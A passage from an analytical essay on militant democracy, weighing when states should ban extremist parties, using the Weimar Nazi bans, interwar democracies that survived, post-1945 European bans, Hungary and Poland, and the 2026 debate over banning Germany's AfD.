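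Hogan bases his argument for potentiality over imminence on how party leaders behave. Under the imminence test, leaders can compare their membership and election results with Refah's to roughly estimate how close they are to a ban. They can then keep the party just small enough to be safe but large enough to make its ideas seem normal. Potentiality is harder to predict because judges ask what the party might achieve. Since people tend to be cautious when risks are uncertain, Hogan expects leaders to stay further below the threshold than the law requires.

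Potentiality also makes it dangerous for a party to exaggerate its size. Extremist groups sometimes do so to look legitimate, but since 2017 a German party that does this may be supplying evidence for its own ban. A party that looks small is safer but will find it harder to attract recruits and voters.

This account is plausible, but Hogan did not test it. He acknowledges that the NPD survived several attempts to ban it without visibly changing its behaviour, but argues that no court had found its aims unconstitutional until 2017, and that afterwards the party knew it was too weak to be banned. He suggests the AfD as a better case, since it repeatedly distanced itself from the NPD, and later from one of its own factions after the domestic intelligence service classified that faction as hostile to the constitution. But such statements may only show that the party was hiding its aims better.

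The argument also assumes that leaders are cautious. Some founders of extremist parties are willing to take large risks. An uncertain threshold could give a fast-growing party a reason to hurry, so that it becomes too popular to ban before anyone applies to a court for a ban.

### When a low threshold is safe

The same uncertainty can frighten harmless parties, and governments can exploit it against their rivals. Hogan therefore defends potentiality only where judges can resist political pressure and what the law protects is narrowly defined. He thinks Germany now meets both conditions, but its Communist Party case shows what can happen when a court is weaker.

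Several judges thought the government's application was premature, and the court delayed its decision. The government responded by looking for ways to restructure the court's jurisdiction. According to Hogan, the judges decided the case in 1956 only once they were convinced that the government would not give way. So the timing of the ban depended partly on the government's power over the court, not just on how dangerous the party was.

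The German court is now much harder to intimidate. In a 2014 survey, 86% of Germans said they trusted it, so a government that attacked it would probably lose public support. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal lacked that protection in practice. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it paralysed the tribunal and then filled it with allies. If a court in that position could ban any party whose success was merely possible, the government might use it to remove the opposition.

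Because the German rule has a narrow object, only parties hostile to the free democratic basic order have to be cautious. Dutch law allows a court to dissolve any association whose activities are "contrary to public order". In 1998 a Dutch court used this rule against a small far-right party, Centre Party '86, because of its racist rhetoric, without discussing whether the party was anti-democratic. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same rule to an association that campaigned to legalise sex between adults and children. That association was no threat to elections, though it may have deserved to be dissolved. If Dutch judges combined such a broad rule with potentiality, many groups that accept democracy would have to worry about a ban.

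Hogan therefore recommends that states without Germany's safeguards require imminent danger before imposing a ban, and that they also use milder measures such as cuts in public funding. He thinks Germany should adopt the same requirement if research shows that waiting is safe there. He cites a study by Tim Bale that found no harmful effects from bans in Turkey, Spain and Belgium, but he does not think evidence from three countries is enough to settle the question for Germany.

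Hogan's advice is hardest to follow in countries with weak courts. He wants a high threshold because a government there can easily misuse an early ban. But a hostile party can also take control of a weak court soon after it wins an election, so the state has less time to act once the danger is imminent. Turkey could ban Refah after the party had led a government because Refah still did not control the prosecutor or the judges. A country that cannot count on such independence would need to make its courts harder to take over before it could safely wait for an imminent danger.

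## What happened when states acted early, and when they waited?

The Weimar Republic, the case people cite most often, banned the Nazis early but did not keep its bans in place, though it is usually described as a state that did nothing until it was too late. German officials first banned the Nazi Party when it was less than four years old, then let it return in 1925. In 1932 they finally banned its private army, but they lifted that ban after two months.

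### The Nazi Party, banned and readmitted

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1922 | Prussia bans the Nazi Party, and every other state except Bavaria follows within a year |
| 9 November 1923 | Bavaria dissolves the party after Hitler's failed putsch in Munich |
| 27 February 1925 | Hitler founds the party again |
| May 1928 | The party wins 2.6% in the national election |
| September 1930 | It wins 18.3% |
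| 13 April 1932 | The national government bans the party's armed organisations, the SA and SS |
| 14 June 1932 | A new government decides to lift the ban on the SA |
| July 1932 | The party wins 37.3% |
| 30 January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor |

Prussia, by far the largest German state, banned the Nazi Party while it was still mostly Bavarian. The historian Paul Hoser writes in *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei* that the ban prevented further expansion in the rest of Germany. But his figures suggest that it did not work very well, since the party grew from 56 local branches outside Bavaria at the end of 1922 to 169 in 1923. In Bavaria the party could recruit openly, and its total membership rose from about 3,000 in 1921 to about 55,000 at the time of the putsch.

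After the putsch, officials had about as much proof of the danger as a state can get before a movement succeeds. Hitler had tried to seize power with armed men, and the Bavarian police had opened fire to stop him. Bavaria dissolved the party the same day and confiscated its property, and a court sentenced Hitler to five years, but within months his supporters were running for office under other names. A successor organisation won 9.3% of the vote in Thuringia in February 1924, according to Literary Hub's *Give a Nazi an Inch and Other Important Lessons from Weimar Germany*, and the conservative parties there then needed its tolerance to govern. In April, two substitute groups running jointly won 17.1% in Bavaria.

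Bavaria ended its state of emergency in February 1925 and let the ban on the Nazi Party lapse, though officials could have tried to keep it. Hitler had left prison early and promised the state's premier that he would act only within the constitution. He refounded the party eleven days after the emergency ended. Bavaria had planned to expel him, but Austria, his native country, objected, so Bavaria barred him from public speaking for two years instead.

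For a while this decision looked sensible. The party won only twelve seats in 1928, and an official who reviewed the case that summer could reasonably have concluded that the ban had been unnecessary or had already worked. Nobody can say how much the early measures contributed to the party's weakness. Hoser calls the speaking ban a handicap, but he attributes the party's later rise to the economic crisis. An essay in UnHerd (2026) finds little evidence that any law could have kept the Nazis out of power, and describes how the mayor of Weimar silenced Hitler there for one weekend in July 1926, to no effect. But one weekend in one town is a poor test of a lasting national ban, and Germany had a national ban for only about fifteen months.

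The government saw the danger when it returned. In December 1929 the interior minister, Carl Severing, circulated a memorandum. Jasper (1960) considers it proof that a new law to protect the republic was needed, but also that seven years of such efforts had failed completely. Over the next two years the government restricted the methods of extremist parties but not the parties themselves. According to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, the police could forbid posters and close meeting places from which violence had started. Decrees banned trucks from political parades, because parties had often used them as armoured cars, and from November 1931 wearing the Nazi brown shirt in public was illegal everywhere. Nazi deputies in the Bavarian parliament, who had immunity from prosecution, repeatedly wore their uniforms in the chamber anyway.

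By the spring of 1932 officials had much better evidence against the Nazis, who were by then much stronger. Police raids in Prussia had uncovered SA plans for a coup. JTA's *Jewish State Official Appears for Prussian Government Against Hitler Before Supreme Court* reports Prussia's evidence that three Nazi leaders had publicly threatened to take power by force if Hitler lost the presidential election. He lost, with 36.8% in the second round. Wilhelm Groener, the interior and defence minister, had already decided that the SA had to be banned. But in a letter of 2 April, published as *Wilhelm Groener on Banning the SA (1932)*, he rejected a law against the party itself and wrote that the movement "can no longer be suppressed by force". He hoped to tame the Nazis by bringing them into coalitions in some states.

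Groener and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning persuaded President Hindenburg to agree to the ban on the SA and SS. Eleven days after it took effect, the Nazis became the largest party in four of the five states that voted, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1932*. Groener and Brüning were both out of office by June, and the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban on the SA as a concession to the Nazis. In July he took over the government of Prussia, which gave him control of the police who had raided the Nazi offices.

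The party's size was only part of why late action failed. In June 1932, seven months before Hitler took office, the government that had replaced his opponents still commanded the army and could have kept the ban, but it chose to lift it in return for the Nazis' toleration.

### The democracies that survived

Other European democracies of the time also faced large extremist parties, and some survived. In *Defending democracy*, the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia (2001) asked whether they survived because of what their leaders did. If democracy lasts only where social conditions already favour it, measures against extremists will work only when the extremists are too weak to matter. Capoccia tested this by looking for governments that had succeeded against strong extremists.

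Giovanni Capoccia recorded the largest share of lower-house seats that anti-democratic and separatist parties held at any time between 1919 and 1939 in eleven countries. All of these countries except Germany remained democracies. He then picked out three survivors that had faced very strong challenges. Extremists had held about a third of the seats in Czechoslovakia and Finland, and just under a quarter in Belgium. He compared these three countries with Germany and Italy, and later made the three survivors the case studies of his book *Defending Democracy* (2005).

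Democracies survived with different amounts of legislation against extremists. Czechoslovakia and Finland had elaborate laws, while Belgium relied on them much less. Germany's democracy failed even though it had several such laws. Capoccia found that the main difference between the survivors and the failures was the behaviour of what he calls border parties, the mainstream parties closest to the extremists in ideology. A border party that is losing voters to an extremist neighbour can stay in a coalition with the centre or leave and seek an alliance with the extremists. The government keeps its majority and can act if the party stays, but may be unable to do anything if it leaves. Large sections of the Italian Liberals allied themselves with the Fascists in 1921 and again in 1924, and Germany's National Conservatives moved towards the far right after 1928. Both groups wrongly expected to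 be the senior partner.

Belgium reacted within months. Rex, an authoritarian Catholic party founded in February 1936, won about 11% of the seats that May. Most of its votes came from the Catholic Party, part of which wanted an alliance with Rex. The Catholic leadership refused and stayed with the Liberals and Socialists. When the three parties could not agree on a government, King Leopold III summoned the leaders of their factions, and they formed a coalition two days later. The new government banned a mass demonstration, kept Rex's leader, Léon Degrelle, off state radio and sped up prosecutions of the party's members. In April 1937 Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels to show how popular he was. The prime minister stood against him with the support of all the traditional parties, and even the Communists stayed out of the race. Degrelle lost badly, and Rex then declined. Belgium did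 not ban it until 1945, after it had collaborated with the German occupation.

Finland waited much longer. The Lapua Movement, a violent far-right organisation that appeared in late 1929, had powerful friends, many of whom also opposed its first target, the Communists. It pressed parliament into passing strict laws against extremists, and by 1931 the state had used them to remove the Communists from public life. Only then did the Agrarian Party, the main party of the centre, stop tolerating Lapua. In early 1932 Lapua began an armed uprising. President Svinhufvud put it down and outlawed the organisation, using the powers that Lapua had demanded. The state acted very late, and it succeeded partly because the chief of staff resisted strong pressure from within the army.

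Czechoslovakia acted early against two parties and waited on a third. In October 1933 it banned two small German nationalist parties, and most of their members moved to a new one, the Sudeten German Home Front. The government spent 1934 arguing about whether to ban that party too. President Masaryk favoured a ban in principle, but the Agrarians opposed it and he feared the coalition would break up. He also thought sitting in parliament would moderate the party, and that the state could dissolve it later if it did not. In the 1935 election about two-thirds of the Sudeten Germans voted for it, and it won more votes than any other party in the country. The government responded with sweeping emergency powers, border fortifications and concessions to moderate Germans. The party did not take power, but Hitler used the Sudeten question to break up the country in 1938 and 1939.

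Capoccia counts Czechoslovakia as a survival because its democracy did not collapse from within. Someone who partly blames Masaryk's decision for 1938 would count the country as a case of a missed threat, but that view would be hard to defend with much confidence. A ban in 1934 would not have removed the German army from the border, and the previous ban had only sent its targets into a larger party.

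The three survivors did not act at a common date or level of extremist support, but each had a majority willing to act when the government needed it. That majority may partly have been a result of the extremists' weakness rather than its cause. Conservatives can more easily stay loyal to the centre when the extremists next to them have 11% of the seats than when those extremists lead the largest party, and after 1932 the democratic parties in the German parliament had too few seats to form a majority. The conservatives' disloyalty may also have had older roots. Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience* points to the lack of democratic competition in Germany, Austria and Italy before the First World War, and to noble landowners who helped turn conservative parties against the new regimes.

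Capoccia's selection also leaves out the worst result of acting early. He excluded countries where the government, the king or the army ended democracy, which removed Austria and most of the new democracies of eastern Europe. That makes sense for a study of how democracies resist extremist parties, but it means the comparison cannot show how often leaders use emergency powers like Finland's to end democracy, as Dollfuss did.

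### Party bans since 1945

West Germany had a chance to act early against the Socialist Reich Party and then keep to its decision. The Federal Constitutional Court banned the party in 1952, a year after it won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony. Its aims were clear to officials because it was an association of Nazi veterans.

However, they feared a takeover less than they feared for Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan to absorb former Nazis quietly into the established parties. Niesen's *Anti-Extremism, Negative Republicanism, Civic Society* (2002) draws on research showing that the party's success threatened that plan. Adenauer's right-wing coalition partners nearly blocked the application to ban the party, and accepted it only because the government also moved against the Communists, whose party the court banned in 1956.

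No openly neo-Nazi party has won a seat in the federal parliament since West Germany banned the Socialist Reich Party. The ban may have helped, because it applied to the whole country and did not lapse with a state of emergency. But West Germany also had rapid economic growth, Allied troops on its territory, and mainstream parties that competed hard for the same voters. If these conditions would have confined the party to a few northern states anyway, the ban was a false alarm, even though the party was repellent.

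Few other European bans resemble this one. Bourne and Casal Bértoa, in *Mapping ‘Militant Democracy’* (2017), surveyed 37 European democracies from 1945 to 2015 and found that 20 had banned at least one party. They counted 52 bans, leaving out France, where it is hard to separate small parties from other associations. Half of the bans applied to parties that could win at most one or two per cent of the vote. Another 14 applied to parties large enough to affect elections or who formed a government, at least in their own region. Most of the rest applied to former ruling parties, such as the Italian Fascists and the Soviet-era Communists in the Baltic states, or to wartime collaborators.

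States sometimes ban large parties, such as Turkey's Refah, which had about 22% of the vote. Vlaams Blok, a Flemish far-right party, had over 24% in Flanders in 2004 when Belgian courts found that it had broken the law against racism. The ruling threatened its public funding and media access, so the party dissolved itself and reappeared almost at once as Vlaams Belang. The paper includes the case but calls it ambiguous.

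The total is weaker evidence about preventing takeovers than it first appears. Turkey accounts for 16 of the 52 bans. The total also counts each successor party separately, so one Basque party and its successors account for six more. Twenty-one bans targeted regional or minority nationalists, usually over alleged links to violence, and such parties could hardly have taken over the national government. A new democracy that outlaws the old dictatorship's party is acting after a takeover has ended. This leaves very few cases in which a state banned a rising party that could plausibly have won national power.

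A state that bans a party with a committed following should expect its supporters to regroup, as they did within months in Bavaria and repeatedly in Turkey after bans on Kurdish parties. The number of successor parties does not prove that bans fail, because a successor may be smaller or more cautious than the party it replaces, and a court can restrict it again.

### Can voters remove a government that has entrenched itself?

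Hungary and Poland are among the 17 countries in the survey that never banned a party. In both, an elected government later used its majority to make itself harder to remove. The governing parties, Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland, looked fairly ordinary when they first won power, so an early ban was never realistic. If late action always failed, both countries should have lost the ability to change their governments.

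A government that entrenches itself usually keeps elections but makes them harder to lose. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution without any opposition votes. It gave loyal officials long terms that would outlast a defeat, and put many policies into laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. It also redrew the constituencies and added "winner compensation", which credits a party's national list with the surplus votes of its winning candidates. In 2014 Fidesz won another two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote. Business owners close to the government also bought up much of the press. Most of these steps were legal, and few would have looked like the end of democracy at the time.

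Polish voters removed Law and Justice from power after eight years. In the October 2023 election it was still the largest party, with about 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. His coalition was well short of the three-fifths majority it needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda was an ally of Law and Justice, and in 2025 voters replaced him with another candidate backed by the party. The new government could therefore run the ministries, but it could not easily undo Law and Justice's changes to the courts.

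Political change took longer in Hungary and was more abrupt when it came. On 12 April 2026, after sixteen years of Fidesz government, the centre-right Tisza party won 53% of the vote on a record turnout of 79.5%, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Viktor Orbán conceded the same night. With nearly all votes counted, Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) gave Tisza 138 of 199 seats and Fidesz 55. Late votes increased Tisza's lead, and Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) cites an analysis finding that the party would have won two-thirds of the seats even without winner compensation.

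Tisza won by enough to amend the constitution that Orbán's party wrote. A narrow win would have left the new government in roughly the same position as Poland's, or a worse one. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, thought the scale of the defeat left Orbán's camp little room to contest the result or obstruct the handover. But it expected the camp to keep considerable resources, including local organisations, a loyal electorate and influence in parts of the media and the economy.

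The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, also faces a problem of fairness. XpatLoop's *Orbán Ousted* (2026) reports that on election night he called on Hungary's president to resign. His predecessor's appointees could obstruct a government that voters chose overwhelmingly if he leaves them in place, but using his two-thirds majority to remove them would look rather like what Fidesz did in 2010, and the next majority may do the same.

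So it can still be possible to act late. Both governments had captured many of the bodies that could restrain them, but they did not control the counting of votes. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of takeover, acting at once was best when losing democracy counted as a loss of 100. If voters will probably be able to remove the movement after some bad years, the loss might be closer to 30. The expected loss is then 4.3 from acting now, 3 from doing nothing and 2.48 from waiting for the sign, so waiting for the sign is best.

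The lower figure does not fit every hostile party. Hitler's government outlawed its competitors within months and never held another free election. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won again in 2023, and police arrested his strongest rival, the mayor of Istanbul, in March 2025. Poland and Hungary are on the list because their voters succeeded in removing the ruling party, which took as long as sixteen years. A party that openly promises to abolish elections deserves an earlier response than one that is likely to tilt them.

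### What the threat looked like at the time

These cases look clearer now than they did to the people who had to decide. Ten days after the September 1930 election, the Press Association dispatch *Situation in Germany* reported that the attorney-general had opened an inquiry that might lead to a treason charge against Hitler. It also reported that Paul Löbe, the speaker of the German parliament, did not fear a dictatorship, because he believed its advocates knew they could not change foreign policy fundamentally without grave danger. The next day, Hitler testified at the treason trial of three army officers. He insisted that his party acted legally, but also said that heads would roll once it came to power, according to GHDI's *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*.

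Prussian officials read the same evidence differently. In a memorandum that year, they called the party a treasonous organisation. The lawyer Robert Kempner republished the memorandum in 1983 as *Der verpaßte Nazi-Stopp*, "the missed chance to stop the Nazis". The officials, not Löbe, were right. But warnings about parties that later disappeared are rarely reprinted, so people who read the reprinted ones will tend to overestimate how reliable such warnings were.

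The larger comparisons have the same gap. Capoccia chose countries where extremists had won many seats, and the survey of bans includes only parties that a state dissolved. Neither would include a movement that reached 4%, quarrelled and fell apart without intervention. Historians remember the NPD's near miss in 1969 partly because German governments later tried to ban the party. Without a count of the movements that faded on their own, nobody can work out from history how often early action would have been a false alarm.

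Even a complete count of cases would not show what would have happened if a state had acted earlier or later. If Bavaria had kept the Nazi Party illegal in 1925, its members might have drifted away during the good years that followed, or one of the substitute parties might have grown in its place after 1929. By the autumn of 1930, the party had 18% of the vote, the government had no majority, and the army's loyalty was in question at a trial in Leipzig. A ban then might have stopped Hitler or started the fighting that the government wanted to avoid.

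## What can be done once the movement is already large?

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, is too strong to escape a ban for being weak, as the NPD did. It came second in the 2025 federal election, and in September 2026 it fell three seats short of a majority in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | The AfD wins 20.8% in the federal election |
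| May 2025 | The domestic intelligence service, which had treated the AfD as a suspected case, classifies it as right-wing extremist |
| 26 February 2026 | An administrative court in Cologne largely suspends the new classification until it has heard the full case |
| 25 June 2026 | The Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings civil-liberties cases, presents a legal opinion that the AfD is unconstitutional |
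| 6 September 2026 | The AfD wins 43.8% and 39 of 83 seats in Saxony-Anhalt |
| 8 December 2026 | Date set for Saxony-Anhalt's parliament to vote on the AfD's candidate for premier |
| 10 March 2027 | Date set for the full hearing in Cologne to begin |

By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD. Federal and state interior ministers discussed the party at a conference in Hamburg that week, but their chairman, Andy Grote, said they had agreed on no further steps, according to *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, a report by the news agency dpa.

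Ulrich Siegmund, the candidate for premier, needs 42 votes in either of the first two rounds, but only a majority of the votes cast in the third. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a small breakaway from the Left, has said that its five deputies will abstain. If everyone else outside the AfD votes against Siegmund, the result is a 39–39 tie. The ballot is secret, so a single defector could make him premier without being identified. Infokava points out that 48 deputies elected an AfD politician as speaker in October, although the AfD and the BSW together have only 44 seats. After two failed rounds, parliament must also vote on whether to call a new election, and Rhein-Zeitung's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* notes that the AfD and the Left together have enough votes to force one.

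If Siegmund wins, he plans to appoint his ministers at once. According to Presse Augsburg's *AfD will nach Ministerpräsidentenwahl sofort Kabinett vereidigen*, the draft agenda allows a two-hour break between his oath and theirs. An AfD minister could be in charge of the state's police that same day. The party would still be far from capturing the German state, because it would not control the federal government, the federal courts or any of the other fifteen states.

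### From potentiality to proof

The AfD's success is clearly possible, so judges would have little reason to spend much time on potentiality. It would be harder to prove that the party as a whole is working to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. The AfD began as a party opposed to the euro, and a state that had restricted it in 2013 would have had almost no evidence for doing so. Grote says the party has an "impressive" history of radicalisation and will probably radicalise further.

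The judges in Cologne were sufficiently certain that some people within the AfD were working against the democratic order. But news.at reports that they could not find that these people shaped the party strongly enough to make its overall tendency hostile to the constitution. The judges ruled in urgent proceedings and may take a different view after the full hearing. Until then, the intelligence service may observe the AfD only as a suspected case.

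The Society for Civil Rights reached the opposite conclusion after a year of research. Its experts found that no faction in the AfD still publicly and persistently opposes the radicals. The party often expels members, but not the ones who stand out for positions hostile to the constitution. The society counts Alice Weidel, one of the party's two leaders, among them. The AfD also keeps a list of extremist organisations whose members may not join. The experts think this list preserves a formal distance while leaving the party free to cooperate with such groups in practice. They also cite statements about former chancellor Angela Merkel as evidence that the party wants politically motivated prosecutions.

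If the experts are right about the expulsions, the radicals are more than a fringe. Leaders who tolerate them for years while expelling others have in effect chosen them. The 2017 judgment allows the court to count behaviour that a party tolerates. But a member's silence is weaker evidence than a written programme, because the member may disagree with the radicals and keep quiet to protect a career. The AfD has also not had a chance to answer the opinion before judges who could order a ban.

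In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court examines the evidence itself and can ban a party that the intelligence service has never classified. Brandenburg's interior minister, Redmann, nevertheless said that the state had not taken even the first step towards a ban, because the classification of the federal party was not in force (Deutschlandfunk, 2026). The Cologne decision should still concern applicants, because evidence that does not convince judges that the whole party is hostile will probably not be enough for a ban, which requires more.

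A ban would also exclude a very large number of people. More than ten million voted for the AfD in 2025, compared with a few hundred thousand for the NPD in 2013. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, published in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one. Judges may not take this into account, but politicians deciding whether to apply for a ban can hardly ignore it.

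Politicians also have to consider the harm of losing. Suppose a ban would bring 10 units of net benefit, after subtracting the harm to voters, and a failed application would do 5 units of harm, because the AfD could campaign as the party that the highest court had cleared. Applying is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one in three. If losing would do as much harm as winning would do good, the chance must be above one in two. Thuringia's interior minister, Georg Maier, can therefore consistently support an application while admitting that he is not completely sure it would succeed, as he does in Deutschlandfunk's *Thüringens Innenminister Maier wirbt für Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Someone who expects a ban to do more harm than good should not apply even if victory is certain.

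### Could a court decide before the next federal election?

The next regular federal election must take place by late March 2029. In the NPD case, the court took just over three years from the application to the judgment. A case against the AfD that took equally long would have had to begin by about February 2026 to finish before the election. If an applicant waits for the Cologne hearing and files in April 2027, a judgment at the same pace would come around June 2030. The Bundesrat also took a year to prepare its NPD application after deciding to file one.

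The court could work faster. It banned the Socialist Reich Party in eleven months, and at that speed an applicant could wait until the spring of 2028 to file. But that party's aims were easy to prove. The AfD would contest the evidence about each faction and each leader, and judges who cut its defence short would risk a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights.

A late judgment would be more disruptive than an early one. Members of the federal parliament lose their seats if the court bans their party, so a ban in 2030 could remove the largest group from a parliament elected the year before, and might even bring down a government. Judges would have to decide whether to enforce the constitution against the result of a recent election, a much harder decision than the one they faced over the NPD.

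Delay also affects who can apply for a ban. Only the federal government, the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the Bundesrat may do so. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, opposes an application. Eva Högl, who runs Bremen's interior ministry, expects a majority in the Bundestag to be hard to find and wants to use the Bundesrat instead, according to Presse Augsburg's *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen*.

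The Bundesrat has 69 votes, and an application needs 35. Each state government casts its three to six votes as a bloc. When coalition partners disagree, their state usually abstains, which has the same effect as voting no. In October 2026 the sociologist Gerald Knaus claimed that only three votes were missing, according to the headline of Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). That count may be optimistic, since a premier who is open to an application still has to persuade a coalition partner.

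Saxony-Anhalt has four votes in the Bundesrat. An AfD government there could not block an application to ban the party on its own, but supporters would have to find their majority among the remaining 65 votes. If the party won a second and a third state, an application could become impossible long before the AfD was close to governing the country. AfD ministers would also sit in the chamber preparing the case against their party, and might learn what evidence the other states had.

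### Should anyone apply?

Supporters of applying for a ban can point out that the Basic Law leaves the decision to judges so that a party's competitors do not make it. If those competitors never apply, they decide the matter themselves, and judges never hear the evidence. Maier says that the constitution requires an application and that nobody should treat it as a political test of courage. ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter in August 2026 calling for an application without delay.

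Their argument about timing is also strong. Most of the evidence about the AfD's aims already exists, and another year of speeches may add little to it. During that year the party could gain control of a police force and votes in the Bundesrat. In the earlier model's terms, the chance that late action works may be falling faster than the warning signs are becoming clearer. People whose legal status the party wants to reduce would bear most of the risk of waiting, and many of them cannot vote.

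In the dpa report *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, Dobrindt says politicians should govern the AfD away rather than ban it. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic (CDU) premier of Hesse, wants to make it easier for people who feel drawn to the party to move to the political centre. He warns that a ban case could take years and still fail. Markus Söder, who leads the CDU's Bavarian sister party, fears that a case could make the AfD a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argues that excluding a party instead of answering it could damage trust in the state, and that voters' concerns about migration, the economy and security would remain.

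Banning the AfD would leave its voters looking for another party, as the bans of 1933 did in Czechoslovakia. It would also look self-interested, because CDU politicians would be helping to remove the party that beat them in Saxony-Anhalt, where the CDU fell from 37.1% in 2021 to 17.2%. Opponents can add that an AfD government might turn out like the one in Poland, which damaged institutions but lost an election, and that a ban would then have been a false alarm.

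Good government is desirable whether or not anyone applies for a ban, but those who rely on it to weaken an intolerant movement rarely say how they would recognise that it had failed. Mainstream parties have tried to win back AfD voters for years while the party has grown. The approach may still have helped, because the AfD might have grown faster without it. But if no election result would count against the approach, its supporters have no way of noticing when time is running out for other measures.

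Supporters of a ban have not explained well what would happen afterwards. A court judgment can dissolve the party, but the police would still have to close its offices in towns where nearly half the voters chose it, and other parties would still have to win over at least some of those voters.

Both sides have reason to prepare the evidence without committing to using it. After the election in Saxony-Anhalt, Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a working group of federal and state officials and outside experts. Correctiv reports that he wanted it to examine every possible legal consequence, with a ban only as a last resort. Such a group would not wrong any voters, and it could recommend against applying for a ban. It would also keep the option of applying open, and might save much of the preparation time, which was a year when the Bundesrat prepared the NPD case.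 Critics fear that even an examination would look like the start of a ban, which may be why the proposal never reached the official agenda in Hamburg.

### What milder measures can still achieve

In 1999 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommended that before banning a party, states consider whether fines, other administrative measures or prosecuting individual members could remedy the danger. Several measures are available against a party of the AfD's size, but some work much better against a smaller one.

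| Measure | What it achieves | How early officials can use it | Whether they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Evidence about aims and conduct | On reasonable suspicion | Yes, quickly |
| Exclusion from state funding | A poorer party that can still stand for election | When they can prove hostile aims, at any size | Yes, it lapses after six years |
| Ban on a regional branch | Removal of the party where it is most radical | When they could ban a party | With difficulty |
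| Disqualification of an individual | Removal of one leader | When they can prove that person's conduct | Yes, a court can limit or end it |
| Local ban | Exclusion from local power | Before the party is strong nationally | Yes, if the law sets a time limit |
| Protection of courts and police | Limits on what any winner can do | At any time before the party can block it | Yes, with the required majority |
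| Different electoral system | Fewer seats for a party that most voters reject | While most voters reject it | Yes, but the party may benefit first |

#### Observation

An intelligence service can start observing a party before the state takes any other measure, and courts can correct it quickly. The judges in Cologne suspended the higher classification nine months after the intelligence service announced it. Other officials can also act on a classification. In August 2026, Brandenburg's government banned AfD advertising and other party material from schools because the state's intelligence service had classified the party's branch there as extremist.

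Classifying a party as extremist may warn voters, but many in Saxony-Anhalt still voted for the AfD. The state's intelligence service classified the party's branch there as extremist in 2023, and three years later the party won 43.8% of the vote. Nobody knows how it would have done without the classification.

Observation also becomes less reliable as the party gains offices. A state's interior minister is responsible for its intelligence service, so an AfD minister would supervise the officials who watch the AfD. In Saxony-Anhalt the party already has members on the body that oversees the service, as Maier notes in Deutschlandfunk's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). The federal service could continue its work, but it might get no help from the state where it most needed information.

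#### Exclusion from state funding

Article 21(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which parliament added after the NPD judgment, allows the Federal Constitutional Court to cut off a hostile party's state funding and tax benefits. The court first used this power in January 2024, against the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"). The applicants had to prove that the party had hostile aims and worked towards them systematically, but not that it might achieve them ("potentiality").

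This difference matters very little for the AfD, because potentiality is the condition it most obviously meets. An applicant would still have to prove the aims of the whole party to the same court. The case would not necessarily be quicker either, since the one against Die Heimat took four and a half years. By the end of that case, Die Heimat won too few votes to qualify for direct payments anyway, so it mainly lost tax benefits.

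Cutting off the AfD's public funding would do much less harm to voters than a ban, because the party could still stand for election and take its seats. An applicant can request this as a fallback in case the court refuses a ban. It could succeed even if the party had no realistic chance of achieving its aims, but both requests would fail if the judges were not convinced that the whole party was hostile. A party with many members and donors might also survive the loss of public money, and could use the loss to raise more.

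#### Banning part of the party

In August 2026 Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, proposed a case against what they call the party's *völkisch* part, which defines the German people by ethnic descent. This is meant to avoid the difficulty of proving the aims of the whole party. The case would concentrate on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who is otherwise sceptical, said he was not closed to the idea.

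German law allows the court to limit a ban to an organisationally independent part of a party. The evidence against a single state branch of the AfD would probably be stronger than the evidence against the whole party, because state intelligence services have already classified several branches as extremist. The judges would also not have to decide what a moderate member in another state wanted. In the earlier model, the chance of winning would rise, and the harm would fall because most AfD voters would keep their party.

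But the remaining party could absorb the people the ban was meant to stop. Members of the Thuringian branch could join the one in Bavaria and keep their influence over the national leadership. The law prohibits organisations that replace a banned one, so judges might later have to decide whether the rest of the AfD had become a replacement. A partial ban would also suggest that the rest of the party was acceptable, which the Society for Civil Rights and the judges in Cologne disagree about. The application would still have to come from the same three bodies, so a partial ban would not solve the problem of finding a majority.

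In *Local Militant Democracy*, Rijpkema observes that theories of militant democracy have nearly always been about whole countries. He argues for more attention to politics below the national level and explores adapting the party ban to states, provinces and towns. He quotes Loewenstein's remark that the Nazis used Germany's many separate regional elections to concentrate their resources on limited targets and make their advance look relentless. Saxony-Anhalt could serve the AfD in a similar way. Infokava reports that the party's leaders regard the state as a blueprint for the 2029 federal election.

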